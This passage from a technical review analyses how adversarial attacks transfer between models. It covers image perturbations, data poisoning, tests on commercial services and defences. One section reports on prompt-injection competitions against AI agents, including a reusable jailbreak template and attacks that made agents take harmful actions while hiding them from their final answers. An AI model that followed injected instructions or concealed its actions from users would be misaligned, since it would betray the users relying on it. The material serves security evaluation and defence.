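| The outer 6 pixels on each side | 67% | 3% |
| The right architecture (one hidden layer too few) | 99% | 10% |
| The right architecture (some layers half as wide) | 82% | 20% |
| Some of the training images | 90% or more | 18% to 19% |
| Control over 38% of the pixels | 80% | 80% |
| Control over 59% of the pixels | 80% | 34% |
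| Control over 82% of the pixels | 80% | 4% |

Hiding features seems to hurt the attacker most, but the table doesn't isolate its effect. In the white-box test, the attacker used the target model itself. In the tests of features, algorithm and instances, the attacker had to train a new surrogate, so the parameters changed as well. The experiment has no surrogate that differs from the target only in its random starting point. Much of the fall from 80% to about 20% could therefore come from using a separate model at all. The outer 3 pixels of an MNIST image are also almost always blank, so hiding them removes little information about the digit.

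The leverage results are easier to interpret because the attacker seems to have used the target model throughout. Losing control over 38% of the pixels, near the edge, did not hurt the attack, but losing control over 59% cut its success rate by more than half.

Papernot and colleagues had earlier reported success rates above 80% for surrogates with various architectures and concluded that the choice of architecture did not matter much. Suciu and colleagues think those surrogates did well because Papernot's team generated the training data in a way that made them closer copies of the target.

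### FAIL applied to poisoning

The second attack, StingRay, poisons the training data so that the finished model mislabels one chosen item but otherwise works almost normally. The attacker can't choose the labels of the poisoned examples, so each one has to look like an ordinary example of its class.

On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the attacker's lack of knowledge hardly affected the success rate. The white-box attack succeeded on the target 70% of the time, and the weaker attackers succeeded 62% to 78% of the time. These differences may be noise, because even the white-box attack succeeded more often on the attacker's copy (78%) than on the target, and the team traced that gap to random variation in the software.

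The results for an Android malware detector were very different. The white-box attack succeeded 50% of the time. An attacker who knew 60% of the detector's features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. Using a different training algorithm or different settings reduced the rate to between 33% and 35%, and having a tenth of the training examples reduced it to 27%. An attacker with full knowledge but control over only about 40% of the features succeeded 32% of the time.

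One possible reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so an attacker can do without some of them. By contrast, knowing that an app can read the user's contacts may reveal little about the web addresses it uses. If so, keeping features secret protects some kinds of system much more than others, and no single ranking of the four dimensions will hold for every kind.

Leverage made a large difference in a third system, which predicts whether an organisation will suffer a data breach. The attack succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker could influence many of the features that change over time, but 5% when they could influence only a few.

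### The eight cases of DUMB

Alecci, Conti and colleagues needed to train a surrogate to test commercial models, but they did not know the target's training data, its architecture or the proportion of examples in each class. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) classifies transfer by these three unknowns. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance.

Class balance can differ even when both sides start from the same data. For example, one developer may train a spam filter on all available messages, while another discards most of the normal ones so that spam makes up half the set.

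Each of the three can match or differ, which gives 2³ = 8 cases. The last column shows the number of model pairs in each case for one task in the experiment.

| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance | Pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | 24 |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | 72 |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | 48 |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | 144 |
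| C5 | Different | Same | Same | 24 |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | 72 |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | 48 |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | 144 |

The experiment used three binary classification tasks: bicycles versus motorbikes, cats versus dogs, and men versus women. For each task, the team collected one set of 10,000 images through Bing and another through Google. On each set, they trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 with four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80. This gave 72 models, or 24 per task.

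They compared 13 attacks. Seven were optimised attacks, which compute a perturbation using a surrogate. The other six were simple edits that need no model, such as blurring the image, removing its colour or covering part of it with a black square. For each optimised attack, they used each model as the surrogate against all 24 models for the same task, which gave 7 × 3 × 24² = 12,096 success rates. They applied each simple edit to the Bing and Google images and tested both sets on all 24 models for each task, which added 6 × 3 × 2 × 24 = 864, for a total of 12,960.

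### What the DUMB experiment found

The optimised attacks worked best in the four cases with matching architectures (C1, C2, C5 and C6). In the other four, they were much weaker and sometimes almost useless. TI-FGSM, the only optimised attack designed to transfer between models, performed best of the group. Its success rate in the task of telling men from women came close to 100% in four of the eight cases.

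The simple edits were weak overall, but their success does not depend on having a good surrogate. The team compared every edit with every optimised attack in each case and task. The edits did better in 261 of the 1,008 comparisons, mostly in the four cases with different architectures, largely because the optimised attacks had become so weak there. The most effective edit was the black square, which was also one of the easiest for a person to notice.

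The effect of class balance depended on which class the attacker wanted to disguise. The detailed results are for the men-and-women task, in which men were the minority class. When the target had been trained on 20% men and 80% women, altering a picture of a man to get the label "woman" worked whatever the surrogate's class balance, but altering a picture of a woman to get the label "man" was extremely difficult. This would be expected if a model learns to favour the more common label. It is a concern for malware detection, where the attacker usually wants to disguise the rarer class.

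DUMB's categories do not capture this result well. They record whether the surrogate and target have the same class balance, but the attack on the minority class worked because of the target's own balance. A surrogate and a target both trained on data that was 20% men would count as matching, but the attack would still be much easier in one direction than in the other.

The evidence on dataset source is weaker. Alecci and colleagues tested its effect by comparing attacks transferred from Bing models to Google models with attacks transferred in the opposite direction. Both directions involve a mismatch, so this comparison can't show how much a mismatch reduces attack success. They saw a difference between the two directions for men and women and almost none for cats and dogs, yet the statistical test they report as significant is for cats and dogs.

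They also say their results conflict with the finding in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that simpler surrogates produce stronger attacks. But they measure simplicity by number of parameters, whereas the earlier study varied regularisation. And they name ResNet-18, the smallest of their three networks, as the most effective surrogate, which seems to support the earlier finding.

### How far the results generalise

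All three networks use designs introduced between 2012 and 2015 and are small by current standards. With only two labels, random guessing is wrong half the time, and causing any error is the same as causing a chosen error. Alecci and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to tasks with more labels.

The team set a loose limit on how much an attack could change an image. They chose the strength of each attack so that the average similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, stayed at 0.4 or above. They tried strengths of up to 30% of the range of each colour value, or about 76 steps on a scale of 255, while most of the image attacks described in earlier sections stayed within 16 steps. Many of the altered images would therefore look damaged to a person, and the success rates are not comparable with those for nearly invisible perturbations.

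Architecture may also matter because models with the same architecture started from the same parameters. The team describes its training as fine-tuning, which normally starts from parameters already trained to classify a large photograph collection. If so, two ResNet models in the experiment began as identical copies, while a ResNet and a VGG had no parameters in common. The attacker would then lose some of the advantage of a matching architecture if both sides trained from scratch.

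### Which mismatch costs the attacker most?

The DUMB experiment suggests that attacks transfer less easily across architectures than across datasets. *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation* (Ye, Yu et al., 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, calling transfer across datasets "much more difficult."

Their attack uses CLIP as the surrogate and trains a generator to alter images so that CLIP no longer matches them with the right descriptions. The method then rewords the descriptions until CLIP matches the images correctly again, which forces the generator to find a better alteration. After ten rounds, the perturbations transfer better to other networks than those from a generator trained without the rewording.

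In the test across architectures, the attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 71.0% to 23.3%, averaged over five families of network, including CLIP itself. In the test across datasets, Ye and colleagues trained generators on comics, paintings or chest X-rays and used them to attack ImageNet photographs. When they added their method to three existing attacks, average success rates ranged from 29.2% to 54.3%.

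These figures cannot be compared directly, because the first pair gives the accuracy that remains after an attack and the second gives success rates. More importantly, the two tests differ in several ways at once. The surrogate was CLIP in the architecture test and a network trained on X-rays in the dataset test, and the targets in the dataset test still had different architectures from the surrogate. So the dataset test adds a large change of data to a change of architecture, and it would be surprising if that made the attack easier. The architecture test also changes the training data, since CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and most of the targets learned from ImageNet.

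The two studies can both be right, because "a different dataset" means different things in them. Photographs of cats from Bing and from Google are two samples of nearly the same population, while a chest X-ray and a holiday photograph have almost nothing in common. Changing from AlexNet to VGG lies between these extremes, so it reduces transfer more than the first change of data and less than the second. In terms of gradient alignment, how much a mismatch reduces transfer depends on how far it turns the surrogate's gradient away from the target's, however the mismatch is classified.

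The size of the change also matters. In the results of Naseer and colleagues, replacing photographs with paintings barely reduced the attack's success, but using a surrogate trained on X-rays reduced it greatly.

FAIL's digit experiment produced a third result. Using the wrong architecture and having incomplete training data hurt the attack about equally, and having features hidden from the attacker hurt it more. DUMB has no category for features, so its experiment could not have found this.

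*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) reports a more recent measurement, which seems at first to favour the dataset. The paper applies four of the eight cases to five detectors of manipulated faces, mainly to test a defence. The table shows the average success of three attacks on undefended detectors. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 9 steps out of 255.

| Case | Detector attacked | Images attacked | Average success rate |
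|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same as the surrogate | FaceForensics++ | 85.7% |
| C3 | Different | FaceForensics++ | 68.7% |
| C5 | Same as the surrogate | Celeb-DF | 53.0% |
| C7 | Different | Celeb-DF | 55.8% |

Changing the dataset lowered the attacker's success rate by about 33 percentage points, almost twice the drop from changing the architecture. But C5 means something different here than in DUMB. Serrano and colleagues trained all the detectors on FaceForensics++ and changed only the images under attack. In C5, the attacker therefore used the target model itself, with full knowledge of its parameters, on images from a different dataset. The low success rate shows that the attacks worked less well on those images. It doesn't measure how much an attacker loses by training a surrogate on the wrong data, because nobody in this experiment did that. The success rate was also slightly higher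 in C7 than in C5, which suggests that these figures depend on more than how closely the surrogate matches the target.

To settle the question, a researcher would need to train surrogates from scratch with small and large changes to both data and architecture, then use them to attack the same targets on the same images. One surrogate should differ from the target only in its random initialization. The results would still only show how much each particular change reduces transfer, because both data and architecture can differ by varying amounts.

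### What each approach can express

The six-dimension scheme reduces DUMB's eight cases to three groups. C1 involves no transfer between models, because in the experiment the attacker has the target itself. C2, C3 and C4 are all cross-model, and C5 to C8 are cross-model and cross-domain. The scheme therefore can't distinguish C2 from C3, although in the experiment the attack worked well in one of these cases and often failed in the other.

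DUMB has no way to describe an attack that moves from images to video, from classification to object detection, or from one chip to another. It assumes that surrogate and target perform the same task on the same kind of input. FAIL can describe an attacker who doesn't know how a system prepares its inputs, which covers some differences in preprocessing, but it has no separate category for a new task or device.

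FAIL also allows for degrees of knowledge. An attacker can know 20% or 60% of the features, and the malware results show that the proportion matters. DUMB records only whether the surrogate and target match on each attribute, so surrogates with 40/60 and 20/80 class balances both count as mismatched with a 50/50 target, although the first is much closer to it.

An attacker's knowledge of the target doesn't determine whether the attacker's choices match it. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture may still choose the right one, since developers often use the same few popular networks. Another may know that a hospital trained its model on its own scans but be unable to get them. FAIL records what the attacker knows and can do, while DUMB records whether the attacker's choices match the target's.

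Alecci and colleagues point out that attackers without white-box access can't tell in advance which of the eight cases they are in. Identifying the case requires the facts they are missing. Trying the attack doesn't identify it either. If few of the altered images fool the target, the attacker may have the wrong architecture, or the target may be unusually robust.

At best, an attacker can estimate how likely each case is. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 90% of images if the architectures match and on 20% if they differ, and that the attacker sees a one-in-four chance of a match. The expected success rate is

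0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20% = 37.5%.

No target would give this result, because the true rate is either 90% or 20%. The chance of a match is also a guess, and it can't be estimated from the DUMB experiment. C4 and C8 contain half of all its pairs only because the experiment used three architectures and four class balances.

Training the surrogate on the target's outputs can make the two models behave more alike, but DUMB would put the attack in the same case before and after that training.

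## Do the categories help to test a deployed system?

The owner of a deployed system knows details that an attacker has to guess, such as the model's architecture and training data, but doesn't know which surrogate and dataset an attacker will start from. There are many possibilities, and a test can cover only a few.

A tester can use the six dimensions as a checklist to find what a published benchmark left unchanged, which is easy to miss in a table of average success rates. For example, the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues varies the model and its defences but not the task. A company that runs an object detector therefore can't learn from it whether attacks made on classifiers would disrupt its product.

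In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) leave out transfer across datasets. They study surrogates and targets trained on the same public images, which they describe as the most common setting. Attackers rarely have a commercial model's training data, so this setting probably makes attacks easier than they would be against a deployed system.

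### The number of combinations

Suppose that a company's image system performs four tasks and runs on three kinds of device. An attacker might use any of five surrogate models and train it on any of three datasets. To try one attack in every combination, the company would need

5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 180 tests.

Ten attacks would need 1,800 tests, and with 1,000 images in each, the company would have to score 1.8 million answers. These totals don't include different attack strengths, defences or versions of the model.

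The company can leave out many of these tests. If its product performs one task on one device, only 15 combinations per attack remain. Even with four tasks and three devices, 20 well-chosen tests are enough to try every pair of settings at least once. That is the minimum, because the surrogates and tasks alone make 20 pairs. These tests would cover any weakness that depends on two settings, such as a particular surrogate and a particular task, but they could miss one that depends on three.

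The categories give no help in deciding which combinations matter most, or how different the three datasets should be.

### Which attacks should a tester run?

The newest attack is not always the best choice for a test. Most papers on new methods claim better transfer than before, but Wang, Ge and colleagues found that many of these methods do not beat older ones under the same conditions. One older method, VMI-FGSM, adjusts each step according to how much the gradient varies around the current image. It succeeded 52.7% of the time on average across the benchmark's thirteen systems. Of the 21 later methods of the same class that the review lists, ten scored lower. One of the ten, AI-FGTM, reached 36.3%, less than the 38.3% of MI-FGSM, a simple early method that carries some of each step's direction into the next.

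The pattern was similar for attacks that transform the image at each step. DEM, which averages gradients over several resized copies, scored 68.1%. Seven of the 15 later methods scored lower, and three of those also scored below DIM (49.6%), the first method of this class. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. Some papers left out strong competitors, and some compared a new image-transforming attack with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker. Image-transforming attacks have still improved, and the best, OPS, reached 91.2%.

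Even this review's summaries need checking against its tables. It says that four methods for weighting or coordinating several surrogates do better than averaging them, but in its results only one did, scoring 67.1% against 66.8% for averaging. The other three scored between 59.7% and 66.2%.

Zhao and colleagues reported the same kind of problem in 2022, after testing 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Many image-transforming attacks make several random copies of the image at each step and average the gradients. More copies improve transfer but take more computation, and earlier papers often compared methods that used different numbers of copies. When Zhao and colleagues gave five methods the same number, the oldest, DIM, did best. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and five copies, DIM fooled the network DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images and Inception-v3 on 69.8%. Admix, a method published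 two years later that blends in parts of other pictures, fooled them on 86.7% and 53.4%.

The 2026 benchmark ranks these two methods the other way round, with Admix at 56.6% and DIM at 49.6%, probably because it fixes the number of steps but lets methods differ in how many copies they use at each step. DEM, which is in effect DIM with several copies, easily beat Admix in the same benchmark. The two studies held different things equal when they compared attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues now recommend that papers report how much computation each attack needs.

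The number of steps can also favour some methods. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with momentum, such as MI-FGSM, worked best within ten steps and sometimes got worse after that. They ran most other kinds of iterative attack for 50 steps to make sure they had finished improving. The 2026 benchmark ran all its untargeted attacks for ten steps, so it may underrate those that improve more slowly.

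Both studies let each colour value change by at most 16 steps out of 255, but this limit doesn't make the attacks equally visible. Zhao and colleagues compared altered images with the originals using FID, a score that rises as two collections of images look less alike. The standard many-step attack scored 34, while the generator by Naseer and colleagues scored 1,099. A tester who cares whether people would notice an attack has to measure visibility separately.

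Other details are easy to overlook:

- **File format.** During an attack, a computer can give a pixel a colour value of 120.4, but ordinary image files store whole numbers, so saving the picture changes the value to 120. Wang, Ge and colleagues advise saving altered images as files before testing them, because a real service receives files.
- **Model version.** The software library torchvision has released new parameters for its ResNet models, which are harder to fool than the old ones. Two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" may therefore have attacked different models.
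- **Defences.** The best attack on an undefended model may not be the best on a defended one. DIM fooled VGG-16 more often than another method, TIM, did (71.0% against 57.9%). Against DiffPure, a defence that tries to clean each image before classifying it, TIM did better (32.3% against 19.9%).

The six-part scheme doesn't count any of these details as a dimension of transfer, but several of them change the results as much as a new target model would. So a benchmark could vary all six dimensions and still rank the attacks wrongly.

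### Tests on commercial services

Scoring an attack is simple when the surrogate and target use the same labels, but commercial services use their own, much longer lists and return several labels at once. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, faced this problem when they attacked image services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service gave "sports" a confidence of 91.7%, "sphere" 86.7% and "baseball" 78.9%. The expected answer came third, although the service had not made a mistake.

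The team therefore looked at each service's answers to unaltered images and chose by hand which labels to accept for each kind of object. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon, or below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, whose scores tend to be lower. An attack counted as a success if none of the accepted labels remained. So the success rate depends partly on the researchers' judgement, as it did when Liu and colleagues judged Clarifai's labels by eye.

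Mao and colleagues used ResNet surrogates of three depths, with and without pretraining, and prepared the training images in three ways. With nine attack algorithms, this made 3 × 2 × 3 × 9 = 162 settings. They tested two other architectures in a separate, smaller comparison because including them throughout would have cost too much. The number of combinations was therefore already a problem for a study that varied only the surrogate and the attack.

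The attacks on object recognition succeeded on an average of 23.2% of images for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba across the ResNet settings. These rates include any images that a service would have got wrong without an attack. Mao and colleagues warn against using them to rank the services, since the choice of objects and accepted labels affects the result. The services may have changed in the more than four years since then, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

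The team compared their results with earlier findings from laboratory models. Their results agreed with one of those findings, that attacks that take a single large step transfer better than those that take many small ones. The single-step attack FGSM caused 7.3 percentage points more errors than a universal perturbation did, while its many-step version caused only 0.3 points more.

Other findings did not hold for the commercial services. An earlier study had found that attacks made on VGG networks transferred best, but Mao and colleagues found that no architecture was clearly the best surrogate. The depth of the surrogate made no clear difference for object recognition. In a second task, telling men from women, the deepest ResNet did about two percentage points worse than the shallowest. They say this conflicts with the advice in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* to use simple surrogates.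 But like Alecci and colleagues, they judged simplicity by a network's size, because measuring how much the loss varies would have taken too much computation.

They also cast doubt on Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks almost never transfer. On average, the services returned the surrogate's wrong label for 2.9% to 10.0% of the altered images. However, this label was usually just the surrogate's own mistake, whereas Liu and colleagues chose labels far in meaning from the correct one. These rates are therefore weak evidence that an attacker could get a particular wrong label.

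Mao and colleagues found that the overall size of a perturbation (the straight-line distance between the original and altered images) predicted transfer much better than the largest single change did. An attack that changes one pixel by 16 steps and an attack that changes every pixel by 16 steps both stay within the usual limit, but the second changes the image far more. Benchmarks that limit only the largest change can therefore favour attacks that change the image more overall while staying within that limit.

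### Choosing surrogates by similarity

No one can test every surrogate, so a tester needs a way to choose a few. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes choosing some surrogates that are similar to the target and some that are not.

Cox and Bunzel first argue that testing for every transfer attack is infeasible. Other researchers have found that adversarial examples fill large connected regions, of about 25 dimensions, in the space of possible images, and that the regions of different models overlap. A tester would have to find every overlap between the target's region and that of any possible surrogate. Cox and Bunzel also cite a proof that a related problem, training a simple classifier on data with outliers, is computationally hard.

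This is a good argument against claims of complete coverage. But a tester who wants only a success rate doesn't have to map the regions, because a fair sample of surrogates would be enough. The harder problem is drawing that sample, since nobody has a list of the surrogates that attackers will use.

Cox and Bunzel measure similarity by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same inputs. The tester gives both networks the same n images and records the numbers that a layer of each computes. For each network, the tester subtracts the average over the images and then calculates how alike every pair of images looks to that network. This gives two n × n tables of similarities, K for the first network and L for the second. Then

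CKA = (K · L)/(|K||L|),

where K · L means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and |K| is the square root of K · K. This has the same form as gradient alignment, but it compares similarities between images rather than gradients. The result is between 0 and 1.

Suppose each network computes one number per image, and the four test images show two cats and then two dogs. Network A gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and network B gives (3, 1, −1, −3), so both separate cats from dogs. Each entry in A's matrix K and B's matrix L is the product of that network's numbers for two images. This makes K · L = 64, |K| = 4 and |L| = 20, so CKA is 64/(4 × 20) = 0.8. Network C gives (1, −1, 1, −1), perhaps because it separates indoor pictures from outdoor ones, and its CKA with network A is 0.

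Cox and Bunzel suggest counting a surrogate as similar if its CKA with the target is about 0.55 or higher, and as dissimilar if it is about 0.35 or lower. They recommend testing with at least three surrogates, including at least one of each kind, and preferably five or more, then using regression to estimate the risk from the results. The thresholds come from an earlier study that compared convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers before transformers. Most pairs of these networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57, with a median of about 0.45.

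The paper contains no experiments, so it's unknown whether this selection finds more weaknesses than choosing surrogates at random. The thresholds are also close to the ends of the usual range. Most available networks would fall between them and count as neither similar nor dissimilar, so a tester might struggle to find even one of each. With three surrogates, any regression would have only three data points.

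Some evidence supports including dissimilar surrogates. Angell and colleagues found that some jailbreaks transferred strongly between language models with dissimilar representations, so a test that used only similar models would miss them. Zhao and colleagues modified an image classifier in several ways to make it a better surrogate, and the versions that transferred best were mostly less similar to the target. They measured similarity differently, using the networks' outputs, but the result suggests that a tester shouldn't assume that risk rises steadily with similarity. Mao and colleagues go further and call model similarity "not a well-defined concept".

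Another gap in the formal selection rule is that it compares each surrogate only with the target. Two surrogates that differ from the target may still be nearly identical to each other, so the second would add little. A tester could fix this by also measuring the CKA between surrogates.

Like Angell and colleagues' measure, CKA requires access to both networks' internal numbers. It also helps to reduce only one factor in the calculation above, the number of surrogates. Cutting them from five to three would reduce the 180 combinations to 108, but the tester would still have to choose among the datasets, tasks and devices.

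### Prompt injection against AI agents

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. Two large public competitions have collected successful attacks on agents and measured how well they transfer.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition run by the company Gray Swan AI in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 language models in 44 simulated workplaces. Participants could give an agent instructions directly or hide them in material it would read. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper's own success rate is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session, not per attempt. Hidden instructions succeeded in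 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure was close to 100% for most models. For models that had taken part in the competition, these figures mix transfer with repetition, since some of the attacks had originally succeeded on the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini provide clearer evidence of transfer, because they had not taken part but were also highly vulnerable.

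Attacks transferred especially well between models from the same developer. One general template, in which the attacker only had to fill in the harmful request, worked in 58% of all scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Such measurements of transfer across both tasks and models are rare.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on the same platform. It covered only hidden instructions, aimed at agents that called software tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

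Developers of some of the models helped design the scenarios, but participants did not know which model they were attacking. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

To measure transfer, they reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Models that can't process images received 2,449. The success rate was 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable target. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

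Transfer depended heavily on its direction. The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit more basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that only a very strong attack gets past the hardest target, and strong attacks tend to work elsewhere too. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak's strength on the source model helps predict whether it transfers.

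Two features of the test make the rates harder to interpret. First, participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, so some of the attacks had been developed on several models. This may make transfer look easier than it is.

Second, language models do not always respond the same way twice. When the team reran attacks on the models they came from, many failed, although the success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. An attack that fails on a new model might therefore also have failed if repeated on the old one, so transfer rates for agents should appear next to the success rate for repeating attacks on their source model. The overall rates also include these repeats. Claude Opus 4.5's 2.5% amounts to about 67 successes, and if half of its own 44 attacks worked again, those 22 repeats would make up about a third of the total.

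The results for new versions of a model may be the most useful to someone who runs an agent, because suppliers keep releasing updates. The same set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, because fixed sets of attacks soon go out of date.

This competition provides weaker evidence on transfer between tasks. The team found 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that together had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single idea can therefore work widely, but its success rate is unknown without the number of failed attempts. The most successful strategies also differed between the three kinds of agent, and only one strategy was in the top three for more than one kind.

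Neither competition tested whether an injection carries over between two different agents built on the same model. A company could test this by collecting injections that work on one of its agents and running each several times on another. It would need to change only the names of tools and files, since an injection that relies on a tool the second agent lacks will fail even if the model is just as susceptible to it.

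## Do the categories help to choose a defence?

Someone who knows how an attack transfers still has to choose a defence. The usual defence against altered images is adversarial training, or training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Most research on defences against transfer is about this method.

### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to make its average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training instead looks for the parameters that give the smallest value of

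mean of [ max ℓ(x + δ) ], where the size of δ is at most ε.

Here x is a training image, ℓ is the loss, and the maximum is over every perturbation δ within the limit ε. Developers approximate the maximum by running an attack on the current network, then update the parameters and repeat. An attack with many steps gets closer to the true maximum but takes more computation, so developers of large networks tried single-step attacks.

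*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this shortcut can go wrong. A network can reach a low loss on single-step attacks by becoming harder to fool, but also if its loss becomes so curved around each image that one step along the gradient does little damage. In the second case, harmful perturbations still exist nearby.

An Inception-v3 network hardened with single-step attacks had this problem. A white-box single-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of ImageNet photographs. The attacker did better without access to the network, since the same kind of attack computed on Inception-v4 caused errors on 36.3%. When the white-box attacker took a small random step before following the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. The hardened network's gradients were also larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so hardening doesn't always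 work by making gradients smaller.

Ensemble adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data. These images are made on other networks, whose parameters stay fixed, so the network in training can't make the attacks weaker. Tramèr and colleagues tested the method with attacks from networks that had played no part in training, and recorded the error rate under the worst of 20 attacks. For the network Inception-ResNet-v2, this was 44.4% with no defence, 34.5% after single-step adversarial training and 27.0% after the ensemble version. The ensemble-trained network got 20.2% of unaltered images wrong, so the worst attack added only about 7 percentage points. That network still failed against white-box attacks with several steps, so the method is more a defence against transfer than a general one.

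### Adversarial training in DUMB's cases

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial training in the eight cases of *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, which are defined by whether surrogate and target match in dataset source, architecture and class balance. The study kept the three two-label tasks and 13 attacks, trained 240 models using ordinary training and nine kinds of adversarial training, and ran about 130,000 evaluations. Attacked images made up 20% of each adversarial training set.

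The main measure is the attack mitigation rate:

(success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before.

If training cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 10%, the mitigation rate is 80%. If the success rate rises from 2% to 3%, the mitigation rate is −50%, although the attack succeeds on only one more image in a hundred.

The best methods worked well against strong attacks. "Adaptive" training, which generates new attacks on the current network and gradually makes them stronger, reached a mitigation rate of 96.69% in the task of telling bicycles from motorbikes. But the mitigation rate was negative in 20.53% of all assessments, meaning adversarial training made the attack more successful. Nearly three quarters of these failures involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time. Failures against the strongest attacks were rare and small, with an average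 mitigation rate of −2.72%.

Marchiori and colleagues report the highest failure rates, 32.00% and 28.70%, in the two cases where both architecture and class balance differ. But these figures are shares of all failures, and those two cases contain half of all the model pairs. Within each case, adversarial training backfired in roughly 8% to 12% of assessments when the architectures matched and 24% to 27% when they differed. Using a different dataset source had little effect.

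This doesn't necessarily mean that adversarial training is a poor defence against surrogates with other architectures. Attacks across architectures were often weak even without it, and the mitigation rate exaggerates small changes in weak attacks. The success rates themselves are more useful to a developer who cares about how many images are misclassified.

### Deepfake detectors on new images

In January 2026, Serrano and colleagues at the company Thales applied the same approach to five detectors of manipulated faces. They used three attacks: FGSM, which takes a single step; PGD, which takes several; and FPBA, which alters individual pixels and the frequency patterns that some detectors rely on. They trained each detector in twelve ways, one of them without attacked images, and tested each trained version on 32 sets of images. Half of the sets came from FaceForensics++, the dataset used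 for training, and half from Celeb-DF. For each dataset, one set was unaltered and the other 15 came from pairing each of the three attacks with each of five undefended surrogates. This gave 12 × 5 × 32 = 1,920 evaluations.

The table shows average success rates over all three attacks, including attacks that a detector was not trained on. "Own design" means that the training attacks came from an undefended detector of the same design.

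| Attacks used in training | Same design, original dataset | Different design, original dataset | Same design, new dataset | Different design, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM, own design | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD, own design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several surrogates | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA, several surrogates | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
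| All three, own design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, several surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On the original dataset, every kind of training helped a lot. Training on PGD attacks from several surrogates cut the attack success rate across detector designs from 68.7% to 14.4%. On the new dataset, the same training cut it only from 55.8% to 54.1%, and several other kinds made the attacks more successful. Training on FGSM alone raised the rate by about 10 percentage points.

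The team also trained detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third. Detectors trained only on FGSM and FPBA still reduced PGD's success rate across designs from 89.8% to 39.5% on the original dataset, but on the new dataset the rate rose from 66.7% to 72.9%. The other two attacks followed the same pattern when left out of training. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the traces that attacks leave in images from the original dataset.

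The good results on the original dataset are also limited. The team made all the test attacks on undefended detectors, so even the 1.1% does not measure how well a hardened detector would resist an attacker who knows its parameters. The same surrogates also appear to have been used for training and for the test attacks. If so, the 14.4% measures resistance to familiar surrogates on new images, which is a weaker result than Tramèr and colleagues' test with unfamiliar surrogates.

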